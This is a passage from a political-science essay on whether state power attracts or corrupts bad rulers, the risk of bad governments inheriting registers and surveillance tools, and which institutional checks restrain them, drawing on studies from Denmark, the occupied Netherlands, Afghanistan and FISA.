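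In Denmark, which regularly comes at or near the top of rankings for clean government, the pattern was the opposite. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. People with degrees in these or closely related fields hold about 60 per cent of the state's administrative jobs. Each student thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported the number they had thought of, winning two kroner if it matched. They did this 40 times. An honest student should match one roll in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

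cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of reported matches − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 matches out of 40, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40 per cent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers out of eight cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

Money seems to explain much of the difference. A graduate's first job in the Danish private sector pays around 5,000 kroner (about $830) a month more than one in the public sector. Students who cared a lot about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, while students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested. Accounting for these two differences reduced the gap in cheating by 30 per cent. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at different hypothetical salaries. When the private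 job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public job cheated 12 percentage points less than those who did not. The gap narrowed as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than those who did not.

In many developing countries with serious corruption, government jobs pay better than private ones, and officials can also take bribes. Someone whose main interest is money might therefore seek a government job in Bangalore and avoid one in Copenhagen. The Danish researchers suggest that Denmark's clean public sector attracts honest recruits, who then keep it clean. If so, a corrupt public sector could stay corrupt by attracting dishonest recruits.

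Comparing two countries can't establish this, since India and Denmark differ in many other ways and the Danish experiment did not vary how corrupt students thought the government was. In a smaller study of 60 Indonesian students, Vivi Alatas and colleagues found no link between taking bribes in a game and wanting a government job. The effects are also modest. In the Danish data, career preference accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in cheating, so both careers attract many honest people and many cheats.

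Still, the Danish result counts against the view that a powerful state attracts bad people simply by being powerful. Denmark has kept a central register of its residents since 1968 and collects close to half of national income in tax, yet its more honest students are the ones who want to run it. Dishonest people probably seek office for what they can take from it, which depends on pay and supervision as well as on how much the state can do.

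Neither experiment included people who want to command the police or lead the country. Both also measured dishonesty about money, which may not be the vice that matters most in a ruler. Robespierre, who helped direct the Terror during the French Revolution, was famous as "the Incorruptible" and might well have passed such a test.

### What power does to people who have it

The most famous wording of the claim that power corrupts comes from an argument about how to write history. In April 1887, the Catholic historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican historian of the papacy whose latest volumes he had reviewed (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*). Acton was amazed that Creighton called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened when they had built and run the Inquisition. Creighton had also urged historians not to look down on people in authority. Acton replied that any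 presumption should be against the powerful, and should grow with their power.

Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they had influence but no authority. On his account, many powerful people were bad before office made them worse, so the passage contains a form of the claim that bad people tend to gain power, as well as the claim that power corrupts.

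Acton's dictum was a rule for how suspicious to be, like Hume's maxim about knaves, and he meant it for judging rulers whom no court had tried. His evidence was a list of rulers who had ordered killings. The list would look much the same whether office had corrupted them or cruel people had been better at gaining office. The historian Herbert Butterfield pointed out in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that the dictum could excuse rulers as easily as condemn them, since a ruler corrupted by office is partly its victim.

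The same ambiguity affects modern data. Among the nurses in Karnataka, those with longer government service reported higher dice totals. Years in a poorly supervised job may have made them less honest, or honest nurses may have left sooner.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by assigning power to people instead of letting them seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They appointed leaders who were free to decide how much real money they and their followers would receive. A leader could benefit the group or take more for himself while reducing the group's total. The researchers varied the number of followers and the leader's discretion over the payouts. In their first study, with 478 participants, more followers and more discretion each led to more selfish choices.

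This could mean only that leaders took better opportunities when they had them, with no change in character. The second study, with 240 participants, comes closer to the corruption claim because it followed leaders over time. Leaders who scored as more honest made fewer antisocial choices at first, but power still affected them. Antisocial choices were most common among leaders with a lot of power and high baseline testosterone.

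A later experiment also linked testosterone to misuse of power. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that researchers told 206 people they had scored highest on a leadership test. They told half that they would be "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Mead and colleagues (2018) found that expecting to be boss raised scores on the entitled and exploitative side of narcissism, but only among people with high testosterone.

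The testosterone results need larger replications. The statistician Andrew Gelman has calculated that detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes about sixteen times as many participants as detecting the main effect. One well-known finding about power and hormones has already failed to replicate. A study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive pose raises testosterone, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues found no such effect in 200 people.

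There is also evidence that power brings out differences between people. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. People who felt more powerful behaved more selfishly if being moral was not an important part of their identity, and less selfishly if it was. This makes it hard to believe that honesty gives leaders no protection against being corrupted by power, although a moral identity is not quite the same as honesty.

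Leaders in these experiments are in a very different position from heads of state. They hold power for about an hour, over small amounts of strangers' money. A president has years in office, flatterers, enemies and a police force, and a dictator may face prison or death if he steps down. Most of these differences seem likely to make real rulers worse, and insecurity is one reason they do harm. But the appointed leaders abused their position even though they had nothing to fear, which gives little reason to hope that secure control of a superintelligence would improve its holder.

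Evidence from real politicians mostly concerns money. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), by Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, compared winners of Indian elections with the runners-up. Both groups had sought office, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from who was attracted to it. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. Holding office clearly made politicians richer, but it might have done so without changing their morals.

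### Why the distinction matters for remedies

If power attracts bad rulers, the obvious remedy is to choose people more carefully, but the Indian study shows that this is hard. Questions about bribery and getting ahead did not predict which nurses would skip work. The dice task did predict this, but it would probably stop working once candidates knew that a job depended on it.

In theory, exams that test ability could even make corruption worse. If private employers pay able people more while the government pays everyone the same, a very able person will want a government job only if something makes up for the lost salary, such as a love of public service or the prospect of bribes. Hanna and Wang found no sign of this problem, but they also found no sign that picking the most able candidates would make the civil service more honest.

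Changing what the job offers may work better than screening applicants. If officials have fewer chances to take bribes, fewer people will apply in order to take them. The Danish answers suggest that raising officials' pay, a common recommendation for reducing their need to steal, would attract more dishonest candidates there. But Barfort and colleagues do not recommend pay cuts in corrupt countries, where a good salary may give officials something to lose.

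If office corrupts the people who hold it, careful recruitment can't be enough, because someone who was honest on the first day may not stay honest. The remedies are to shorten the time anyone holds power and to reduce what one person can do alone. A term limit eventually removes a corrupted ruler, but it also means that a ruler in the final term can't be motivated to behave by the prospect of re-election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors in their last permitted term. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less.

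Dividing authority helps whether power attracts bad rulers or makes rulers bad, because an office that can do little alone is less useful to bad people and less tempting to good ones. Outside enforcement can also matter more than character. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York's parking tickets, and Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid. After the city gained the power to confiscate offenders' licence plates, unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 per cent.

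So a stronger apparatus does not necessarily raise *p*, the share of years a country spends under a government with harmful aims. It is more likely to do so when it creates posts that let one person take or command a great deal without anyone else's consent. A government that weakens its auditors and courts gives existing posts this kind of power. It may then attract different recruits, many of whom will still be in their jobs after it loses power.

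## What happens when a bad government inherits a good government's tools

A new government inherits its predecessor's staff, files, equipment and legal powers, including anything that earlier governments collected for harmless reasons. People who worry about the inheritance problem most often cite the Netherlands under German occupation.

### The Dutch population register

By 1940, Dutch municipalities kept a card for every resident that recorded their religion and followed them from town to town. Officials used the cards for everyday administration, and nobody had designed the system for persecution. The Dutch government was wary of such tools and rejected compulsory identity cards shortly before Germany invaded that May.

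The German occupiers took over the Dutch registers along with the officials who ran them. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,820 people registered and hardly anyone refused, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Local officials copied the details onto the population cards and sent the forms to a central inspectorate in The Hague. Over several months, its staff and 25 typists from the Jewish Council turned the forms into a card index of the country's Jews, with one copy for the German agency that chose whom to deport. This was too slow for the German security police, who also demanded lists directly from the municipalities. The occupiers also introduced an identity card that was hard to forge. Trains to the death camps began to leave in July 1942.

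According to the Anne Frank House, about 104,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, or 74 per cent, did not survive the Holocaust. The death rate was about 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. All three countries had been parliamentary democracies for decades, and Jews in each had been legally equal for almost 150 years.

The historian Johan Blom thought that the nearly complete Dutch registration and the identity cards were the most important reason for the difference. The Germans also ordered Jews to register in Belgium and occupied France, but people there were more used to evading officials and the records were worse. Other differences between the countries complicate the comparison. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, while the military administrations in Belgium and France were less eager to help with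 deportations. The Netherlands also had few forests to hide in and no friendly border.

Croes tested Blom's explanation by comparing survival rates within the Netherlands. He and Peter Tammes matched wartime lists of 126,619 Jews in 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet survival ranged from 20 per cent in the province of Drenthe to 51 per cent in Utrecht and 56 per cent in Zeeland, where few Jews lived. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes concluded that registration could not explain the low national rate and pointed instead to the hunt for people in hiding. The German police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where roughly as many hid.

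Local events mattered. In Groningen, which had one of the lowest survival rates, the Germans took younger heads of households for forced labour as early as July 1942. Researchers quoted by NL Times think this effectively made hostages of their families, few of whom then went into hiding.

But Croes's data don't fully support his conclusion about the register. Something that is the same everywhere in a country can't explain why its towns differ, but it can still raise deaths in all of them. If good records had lowered survival by 20 percentage points in every Dutch municipality, the gaps between municipalities would be the same. And even in Utrecht and Zeeland, survival was below the Belgian average of about 60 per cent. The local figures do show that being on the register didn't mean certain death. Good records made it easier to find people at home and harder to live under a false name. How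 many people died as a result depended on who was looking for them, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate.

### Census records and Japanese Americans

In the United States, officials turned harmless records against a minority without any change of regime. In 1940, the law barred the Census Bureau from revealing information that identified individuals. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Roosevelt administration decided to remove people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. The Bureau supplied figures from the 1940 census showing where they lived, down to small areas of cities. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that these figures identified nobody but showed the authorities which blocks to go to.

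The Census Bureau later released names as well. Anderson and Seltzer, a historian and a statistician who searched the archives, traced how the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 set aside the confidentiality of census records. The Bureau had helped lobby for the change, they told the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington because it was investigating threats against the president. The man whose reported remark had caused alarm was already in a mental hospital. The Secret Service received information on 79 people within seven days, HeraldNet reported. Seltzer suspected from the speed that officials had done this before, though the records do not show that they released names from anywhere else. Census records became confidential again in 1947.

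The list of 79 names probably made little difference. The neighbourhood figures mattered more, because they helped the army remove more than 110,000 people within months. The army could have found most of them without the Bureau, since they were a visible minority who often lived close together, but it would have taken longer.

This case is awkward for an argument about bad successors, because the president whose officials had taken the census was still in office and Congress had voted to change the law. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, summarised the researchers' view that the Bureau broke no law because Congress had changed it. As with the British camps in South Africa, many of the victims had no vote, in this case because the law barred immigrants from Japan from becoming citizens. So an apparatus can do serious harm in years that most people would consider well governed, and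 that harm has to be subtracted from the benefit of those years.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan

The Taliban's capture of Kabul in August 2021 is closer to a pure case of inheritance. The insurgents took over buildings full of records that the Afghan government had made partly to protect itself from them.

Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* describes six systems that foreign governments and institutions paid for or helped build. One held the fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of soldiers and police, to keep the Taliban from infiltrating their ranks. Another, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, handled their salaries and listed their relatives. The Supreme Court's payroll included judges' addresses and the number plates of their cars. The American military had its own database of records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan,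 and its troops carried handheld scanners that stored several thousand profiles each.

It is less clear how much of this the Taliban could use. According to an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, summarised in Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, the captured scanners gave only limited access because most of the data was on secure servers elsewhere, and the pay system was a bigger danger. One former official said the Taliban did get into the pay system. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country.

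There is testimony that the Taliban used at least some of the tools. A former commander said they held him for 12 days, scanned his irises and told him they would kill him if the machine showed that he had been in the military, but it found no match. A judge who had fled her home learned that Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's address, which she believed was recorded only in the court's system. Human Rights Watch documented 47 killings or disappearances of former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule, but nobody knows how many of them the Taliban found through a database. Fighters also had paper lists and photographs at checkpoints, and presumably informers. In 2016 and 2017, years before the Taliban captured the capital, journalists reported that its fighters were using scanners to pick out members of the security forces on buses and execute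 them.

Many Afghans had expected something like this. A deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had concealed their profession. Such caution protects people but makes the records less useful to the government that collects them.

### A model of changing governments

None of these cases can show whether building the tools was a mistake, because that also depends on how long good governments would hold them. The earlier formula took the share of years under bad governments as given, but a slightly more detailed model derives it from how often governments change.

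Suppose a good government turns bad at a rate of *a* per year and a bad one turns good at a rate of *b*. The apparatus yields a benefit of *g* in each good year and does extra harm of *h* in each bad one. (The letter *b* stood for the benefit before, and now stands for recovery.) In the long run, changes for the worse must be as frequent as changes for the better, so *a* times the share of good years equals *b* times the share of bad ones. This gives

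share of bad years = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

With this share in the earlier formula, building the apparatus pays if

*h* < (*b* / *a*) × *g*.

If a good government has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad each year (*a*) and a bad one has a 4 per cent chance of turning good (*b*), good government lasts a century on average and bad government lasts 25 years. Bad governments therefore hold power in a fifth of all years, and the apparatus is worth having if the harm it does in a bad year is less than four times the good it does in a good year.

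The apparatus may also help a bad ruler stay in power, and AI could strengthen this effect by replacing people who might refuse orders. If *b* falls to 0.5 per cent, the average bad spell lasts 200 years, 67 per cent of years are bad, and the limit drops to *h* = 0.5*g*.

These long-run figures give a year three centuries away as much weight as next year, and they ignore the advantage of starting with a good government. Discounting the future at a rate of *r* per year corrects for both. It works like an extra way out of a bad spell, so *r* is simply added to *b*, and the weight on bad years becomes

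*a* / (*a* + *b* + *r*).

The limit becomes (*b* + *r*) / *a* times *g*. With *r* at 3 per cent, the limit is 7*g* if the apparatus does not entrench bad rulers and 3.5*g* if it does. Entrenchment therefore halves the limit, whereas it cut the limit to an eighth in the long-run version.

Whether to discount is partly a moral question, since people living under a dictatorship in 2150 will suffer no less because they were born later. But *r* can also stand for the yearly chance that the apparatus becomes obsolete, as a Dutch card index from 1941 would be little use to a tyrant today. Obsolescence is a good reason to give distant years less weight, even if we care about future people as much as present ones.

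Both limits for the entrenched case are too high, because they include only the harm the ruler does with the apparatus. An apparatus that prolongs bad rule also adds years of the other harm a bad government does. If that other harm is *k* per year, then in the discounted version, where entrenchment raises the weight on bad years from 12.5 to 22.2 per cent, the limit falls from 3.5*g* to about 3.5*g* − 0.44*k*. If *k* is four times *g*, the limit is about 1.75*g*.

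### How often democracies fail and recover

Those rates are assumptions. Data on democratic breakdown provide a rough check, although they measure whether governments are accountable and are only weak evidence of what those governments aim to do.

A yearly risk of 1 per cent looks too pessimistic for an old, rich democracy. Good Authority, a political science website, published estimates of the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, from a model that uses income, growth, political history and conditions in neighbouring countries. The risk reached almost 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century and was under 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Compared with that 2016 figure, the model put the risk 78 times higher for Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972, a year before each democracy fell. Those multiples come to yearly risks of at most about 2.6 and 6.8 per cent.

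A Skeptonomics blog post, *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, took a simpler approach and found no breakdowns in 1,076 country-years of democracies more than 50 years old. With 95 per cent confidence, that puts the yearly risk below about 0.34 per cent, which is still ten times the other estimate. The calculation treats every country-year as independent, but a war or depression can threaten many democracies at once, so the true uncertainty is larger.

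Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, also judged a breakdown of American democracy extremely unlikely and found the share of democracies worldwide close to its all-time high. But Kaufman (2025) objects that such studies leave out the much larger number of cases in which democracies backslide without collapsing.

An inherited apparatus becomes more dangerous as soon as fewer people can stop its use. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg scores countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy, using the judgements of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative constraints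 on the executive fell by a third in 2025, but its elections remained largely unaffected, so a count of democratic breakdowns alone would miss the decline.

The limit on *h* is very sensitive to this choice:

| Yearly rate at which good governments turn bad (*a*) | Long run, *b* = 4% | Long run, *b* = 0.5% | Discounted at 3%, *b* = 4% | Discounted at 3%, *b* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40*g* | 5*g* | 70*g* | 35*g* |
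| 1% | 4*g* | 0.5*g* | 7*g* | 3.5*g* |
| 3% | 1.3*g* | 0.2*g* | 2.3*g* | 1.2*g* |

If a country's risk of a bad government taking power is as low as the lowest estimates suggest, even a tool that would do far more harm under a bad government than good under a good one passes the test. Building the same tool would be reckless in a country like Germany in 1932.

A single rate does not describe recovery very well. A policy brief from the V-Dem Institute reports that democracy returned after 54 per cent of breakdowns in the past 30 years. Most recoveries came, on average, within five years of the start of the decline. At a constant 4 per cent a year, only 18 per cent of bad governments would be gone after five years. The real rate is probably well above 4 per cent at first and much lower for regimes that survive their early years. Recovery also may not last. The brief cites Zambia as a recent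 example of a democracy that recovered, whereas Nord and colleagues use it to illustrate how fragile such recoveries can be.

None of these datasets shows whether a stronger apparatus lowers *b*, and the model's gloomiest results depend on it.

### Why some rulers hold back

Politicians have selfish reasons to worry about what their successors will inherit. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson built a model around this worry, and *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009) sets out a simple version of it.

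Two groups each make up half the population. One of them holds power and decides how much to invest in the capacity to collect taxes next period, by which time it will have lost power with probability *q*. With probability *f*, the country will then badly need something that benefits everyone, such as defence against an invader, and whoever governs will spend the taxes on that. Otherwise the group in power will keep the money for its own members. Since they are only half the population, each of them receives two units for every unit of tax per head. To the group deciding today, the expected value of an extra unit of revenue is therefore

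*f* × *v* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *q*) × 2,

where *v* is the value of the shared good. The group invests only if this exceeds 1, because each unit of revenue also costs taxpayers a unit of income.

Suppose *f* is 20 per cent and *v* is 3. A group with a 10 per cent chance of losing power values the extra revenue at 2.04 and invests. If its chance of losing power is 80 per cent, the value falls to 0.92 and it doesn't invest, because the investment would mostly help its opponents tax it.

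Institutions can remove this fear. In *Weak States And Steady States*, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2010) let the game continue indefinitely and required whoever governs to give the other group some share of any handouts. If the required share is large enough, governments build up tax capacity and spend the revenue on public goods, however often power changes hands. If the required share is small and power changes hands often, the state ends up weak and provides too little for everyone. If the share is small but the rulers are secure, they build as much capacity as they can and use it to enrich their own side.

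In this model, insecure governments hold back from building the state apparatus, while those most likely to exploit it for a long time build the most. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes prudence will keep states modest. Restraint also has a downside, since in the weak state both groups could be better off if they agreed to build more capacity and limit handouts.

A ruler who fears losing power may expand the secret police, because a better one helps keep the ruler in office. Better tax collection has no such effect in the basic model. Besley and Persson come close to the secret police case in a version where both groups can raise armies and greater capacity to tax makes control of the state more valuable. When there is no pressing shared need, the outcome depends on how large the government's revenue is relative to wages. If it is small, there is peace. If it is larger, the government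 pays for an army to hold the opposition down, and if it is larger still, the opposition also arms and there is civil war.

The evidence for the model is thin. Besley and Persson knew of no systematic test of the prediction that secure governments build more capacity. Their illustration was Britain after 1688, where taxes rose to 20 per cent of national income during more than 40 years of dominance by the Whig party. That example also fits another explanation, that Parliament's control of the budget made people willing to pay taxes.

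### Would a bad government build the tools anyway?

Perhaps the best objection to holding back is that it achieves very little. A bad government that wants a register can make one, so the good government gives up the benefit every year and its citizens gain only the time the bad one needs to build its own. The occupied Netherlands provides some support for this. The Dutch government had refused to introduce identity cards, but the Germans introduced them within about a year of invading.

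The length of the delay therefore matters. Suppose a bad government that inherits nothing needs *D* years to build the apparatus, and the next good government scraps it again. Inheritance then adds harm only in the first *D* years of each bad spell. Because some spells end sooner and later years are discounted, those years account for a share 1 − *e*^(−(*b* + *r*)*D*) of the harm from bad years, and the limit on *h* is the earlier one divided by this share. With the original rates and 3 per cent discounting, the results are:

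| Years a bad government needs to build the tools | Share of the harm that inheritance adds | Limit on *h* | Chance that the ruler falls before the tools are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 104*g* | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 24*g* | 18% |
| 10 | 50% | 14*g* | 33% |
| 20 | 75% | 9*g* | 55% |
| Never able to | 100% | 7*g* | 100% |

If the tools take only a year to build, they have to do more than a hundred times as much harm as good before not building them makes sense. That test is hard to meet for something like a tax office, but much easier for a tool with almost no benefit, such as the NSA's telephone records.

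If the tools keep bad rulers in power, a delay is worth more than the limits in the table suggest. At the original recovery rate, a ruler who starts without the tools has a 33 per cent chance of falling within ten years. For a ruler who inherits them, the recovery rate is 0.5 per cent and the chance of falling is 5 per cent. If countries that recover mostly do so early, as V-Dem's figures suggest, even a delay of a few years covers much of the period when a bad government is easiest to remove.

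A short delay could also outlast a panic. If the American army had needed until the summer of 1942 to find out where Japanese Americans lived, the removals would have started after the Battle of Midway, when a Japanese attack on the West Coast was much less likely. The army might still have carried them out.

How long a delay lasts depends on what the bad government has to replace. It can buy scanners and cameras, and it may be able to recruit or coerce the people who run them. But Human Rights Watch heard that the Taliban detained two senior employees of a company to make it keep one of the Afghan systems running, and that the company refused. Records of the past are the hardest to replace. The Taliban could not have compiled a list of the old government's police after taking power, because few officers would have come forward to enrol. The same goes for anything that people told a government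 only because they trusted it. The objection that a bad government would build the tools anyway is therefore strong for equipment but weak for old personal records.

A good government might instead build the apparatus and destroy the dangerous parts when it sees trouble coming. If the Americans did remove the pay system's servers from Kabul, they did so with a week to spare. Destroying every copy is harder. After the liberation, the Dutch government had the registration forms destroyed and told municipalities to send in the population cards marked with a "J". But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police, and six decades later Croes and Tammes used those lists to work out who had survived.

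## Can institutions keep a powerful state accountable?

Dangerous tools are hard to destroy in time, so defenders of strong states would rather control the people who hold them. They can argue that many countries already do this. Denmark's government knows more about its residents than many dictators know about their subjects, yet few Danes have reason to fear it. If checks on power reliably produce governments like Denmark's, it matters much less who inherits the tools.

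### Five kinds of check

Checks work in different ways and fail for different reasons:

| Check | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Officials need someone else's approval before they act, as when police ask a judge for a search warrant | A judge who understands the request and can safely refuse it, and no way for officials to act without her |
| Later review | A court, auditor or inspector examines what officials did and can reverse it or punish them | Honest records, someone entitled to complain, and officials who obey the ruling |
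| Disclosure | People outside the government find out what it is doing | Insiders who report or leak, a press that can publish, and a public that minds |
| Removal from office | Voters or legislators dismiss the people responsible | A fair contest, an opposition able to win it, and a loser who leaves |
| Refusal | The people who must carry out an order don't do it | An order that needs many people's help, people who know what it is for, and some confidence that others will refuse too |

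In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin's government quarter and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The coup failed after four days because senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. But soldiers who are able to refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse a lawful government's. Army commanders had helped Kapp at the start by declining to fire on the rebels, and the elected ministers had to flee.

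The other four checks depend on refusal in the end. A court has no troops of its own, so if a ruler ignores its judgment, the judgment matters only if officials stop following the ruler. The same goes for an election that the loser disputes. (Automation could weaken this support by removing the officials.)

### The narrow corridor

Many dictatorships have had checks on their power only on paper. The Soviet constitution of 1936, for example, guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that whether such rules bind a state depends on how its power compares with society's, meaning ordinary people's ability to organise, protest and withhold cooperation. In their account, if society is much stronger, no state can stop feuds or protect people from oppressive customs, but a state that is much stronger than society becomes despotic. Liberty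 survives only in a corridor between these extremes, and staying there requires both the state and society to keep getting stronger.

The formal model treats state and society as rivals in a race, where each side's chance of winning a conflict depends on the difference between their strengths. When the two are nearly equal, a little extra strength can decide the outcome, so both have good reason to invest. When the state raises new taxes, for example, people form unions and parties that demand more from it, and it builds more capacity to meet those demands. When one side is far ahead, a little extra strength would not help the weaker side, so it stops investing, and the stronger side can then invest less too. Depending on whether one side is far ahead, and which, a country ends up with a weak state, a despotic state or an "inclusive" one. The inclusive state is the most capable of the three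 because its society keeps pushing it.

If this is right, the same pressure should have opposite effects in countries that start from different positions. Acemoglu and Robinson compare how three places responded to war. In seventeenth-century Prussia, where the assemblies of nobles and towns were already losing power, the ruler used war to build a standing army and tax without their consent. Swiss communities that already governed themselves formed a confederation against the Habsburgs that gradually became a capable state, which they still controlled. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans for centuries but gave very little authority to any central government.

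Three cases chosen because they fit can't establish much, and there is no good independent measure of how strong a society is. Inferring from a country's freedom that its society must have been strong, and then crediting that strength for the freedom, is as circular as calling a government bad because it exploits its apparatus.

A second problem is that an organised society may not want liberty. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), counted the clubs and associations in 229 German towns between the wars. The Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with more choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' societies. Towns with one standard deviation more associations had at least 15 per cent faster entry into the party. The link disappeared in German states with more stable governments. So a strong society may matter less than working institutions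 through which its members can pursue what they want.

The theory corrects the argument against state power in one useful way. It implies that a new register or police force is most dangerous when the public's means of resisting it stay the same or shrink, so both those means and the size of the apparatus need watching.

### Which checks go with less repression?

Researchers who compare countries usually score how often each government kills, tortures or jails people for political reasons, using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong did this for 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004). They found that repression hardly changed with the level of democracy below about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, but fell with each further step above that.

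A country with half a set of checks may therefore get almost no protection from them. The finding also suggests that a democracy can lose most of its protection while it still holds competitive elections. However, the scale combines several features of government, so it can't show which of them provide the protection.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) tested how well different factors predict repression. Because a factor can be statistically significant in one dataset but useless for prediction outside it, they fitted models to part of the data and tested them on the rest. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Few of the factors that earlier researchers had stressed improved the predictions much. Democracy predicted political imprisonment much better than it predicted killing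 or torture, but Hill and Jones suspected that this was partly because a government that jails its opponents gets a lower democracy score for doing so. Features of the legal system, such as independent courts, predicted repression well.

This fits the idea that later review restrains governments, but the causation could run the other way, because a government that doesn't want to torture anyone loses little by leaving its judges alone.

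If checks limit what a leader can do, it should matter less who the leader is. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this related question with a cleaner design in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy. A death could raise or lower growth depending on how good the leader was, so they tested whether growth changed more than usual in either direction. It did in autocracies, but there was no clear effect in democracies. Across all the countries, a leader who was one standard deviation better added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

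This is some of the best evidence that constraints make a country's fate depend less on its ruler's character, although growth is a poor proxy for repression and 57 deaths is a small sample to split in two. Constraints probably also hold back unusually good rulers.

### From COINTELPRO to Section 702

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes to disrupt political movements, even though the United States had independent courts, a free press and regular elections. The targets included communists, civil rights leaders, Black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people sacked and spread false rumours that activists were informers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a recording from bugged hotel rooms, with a letter that he read as telling him to kill himself.

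Prior authorisation did not protect King, because the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, had approved wiretaps on his telephones the year before. The FBI's programmes were exposed after activists broke into a small bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and posted its files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the bureau since 1924, closed the programmes a month later. In 1970, President Richard Nixon had approved a plan for burglaries and mail-opening against domestic radicals, but he dropped it within days because Hoover objected, apparently more from fear of exposure than from principle.

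A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It counted more than 2,300 COINTELPRO actions and found abuses under presidents of both parties since the 1930s. Church also warned on television that if a dictator ever took over, he would inherit NSA technology that would leave Americans nowhere to hide.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It created a secret court, which now has eleven judges chosen by the chief justice. To wiretap someone in the country for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

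The court rarely rejects applications. By 2012 it had turned down about a dozen of some 34,000. The government says this is because judges send weak applications back for changes, and some public evidence supports this. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, describes a recent case. In February 2025 the court denied a request to collect intelligence about drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly include a strict enough test for using information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

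In 2008 Congress loosened the requirement for surveillance of foreigners abroad. Under Section 702 of the act, the court approves general procedures once a year, and the agencies then pick their own targets without an order for each. They had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target exchanges messages with an American, the American's messages are stored in the same databases as the target's, and the FBI can search its share of this data for the American's name without a warrant.

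Unlike the telephone records, this programme seems useful. The government credits it with more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Officials also say it helped them find the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). These are the agencies' own claims about secret work, so outsiders can't easily test them.

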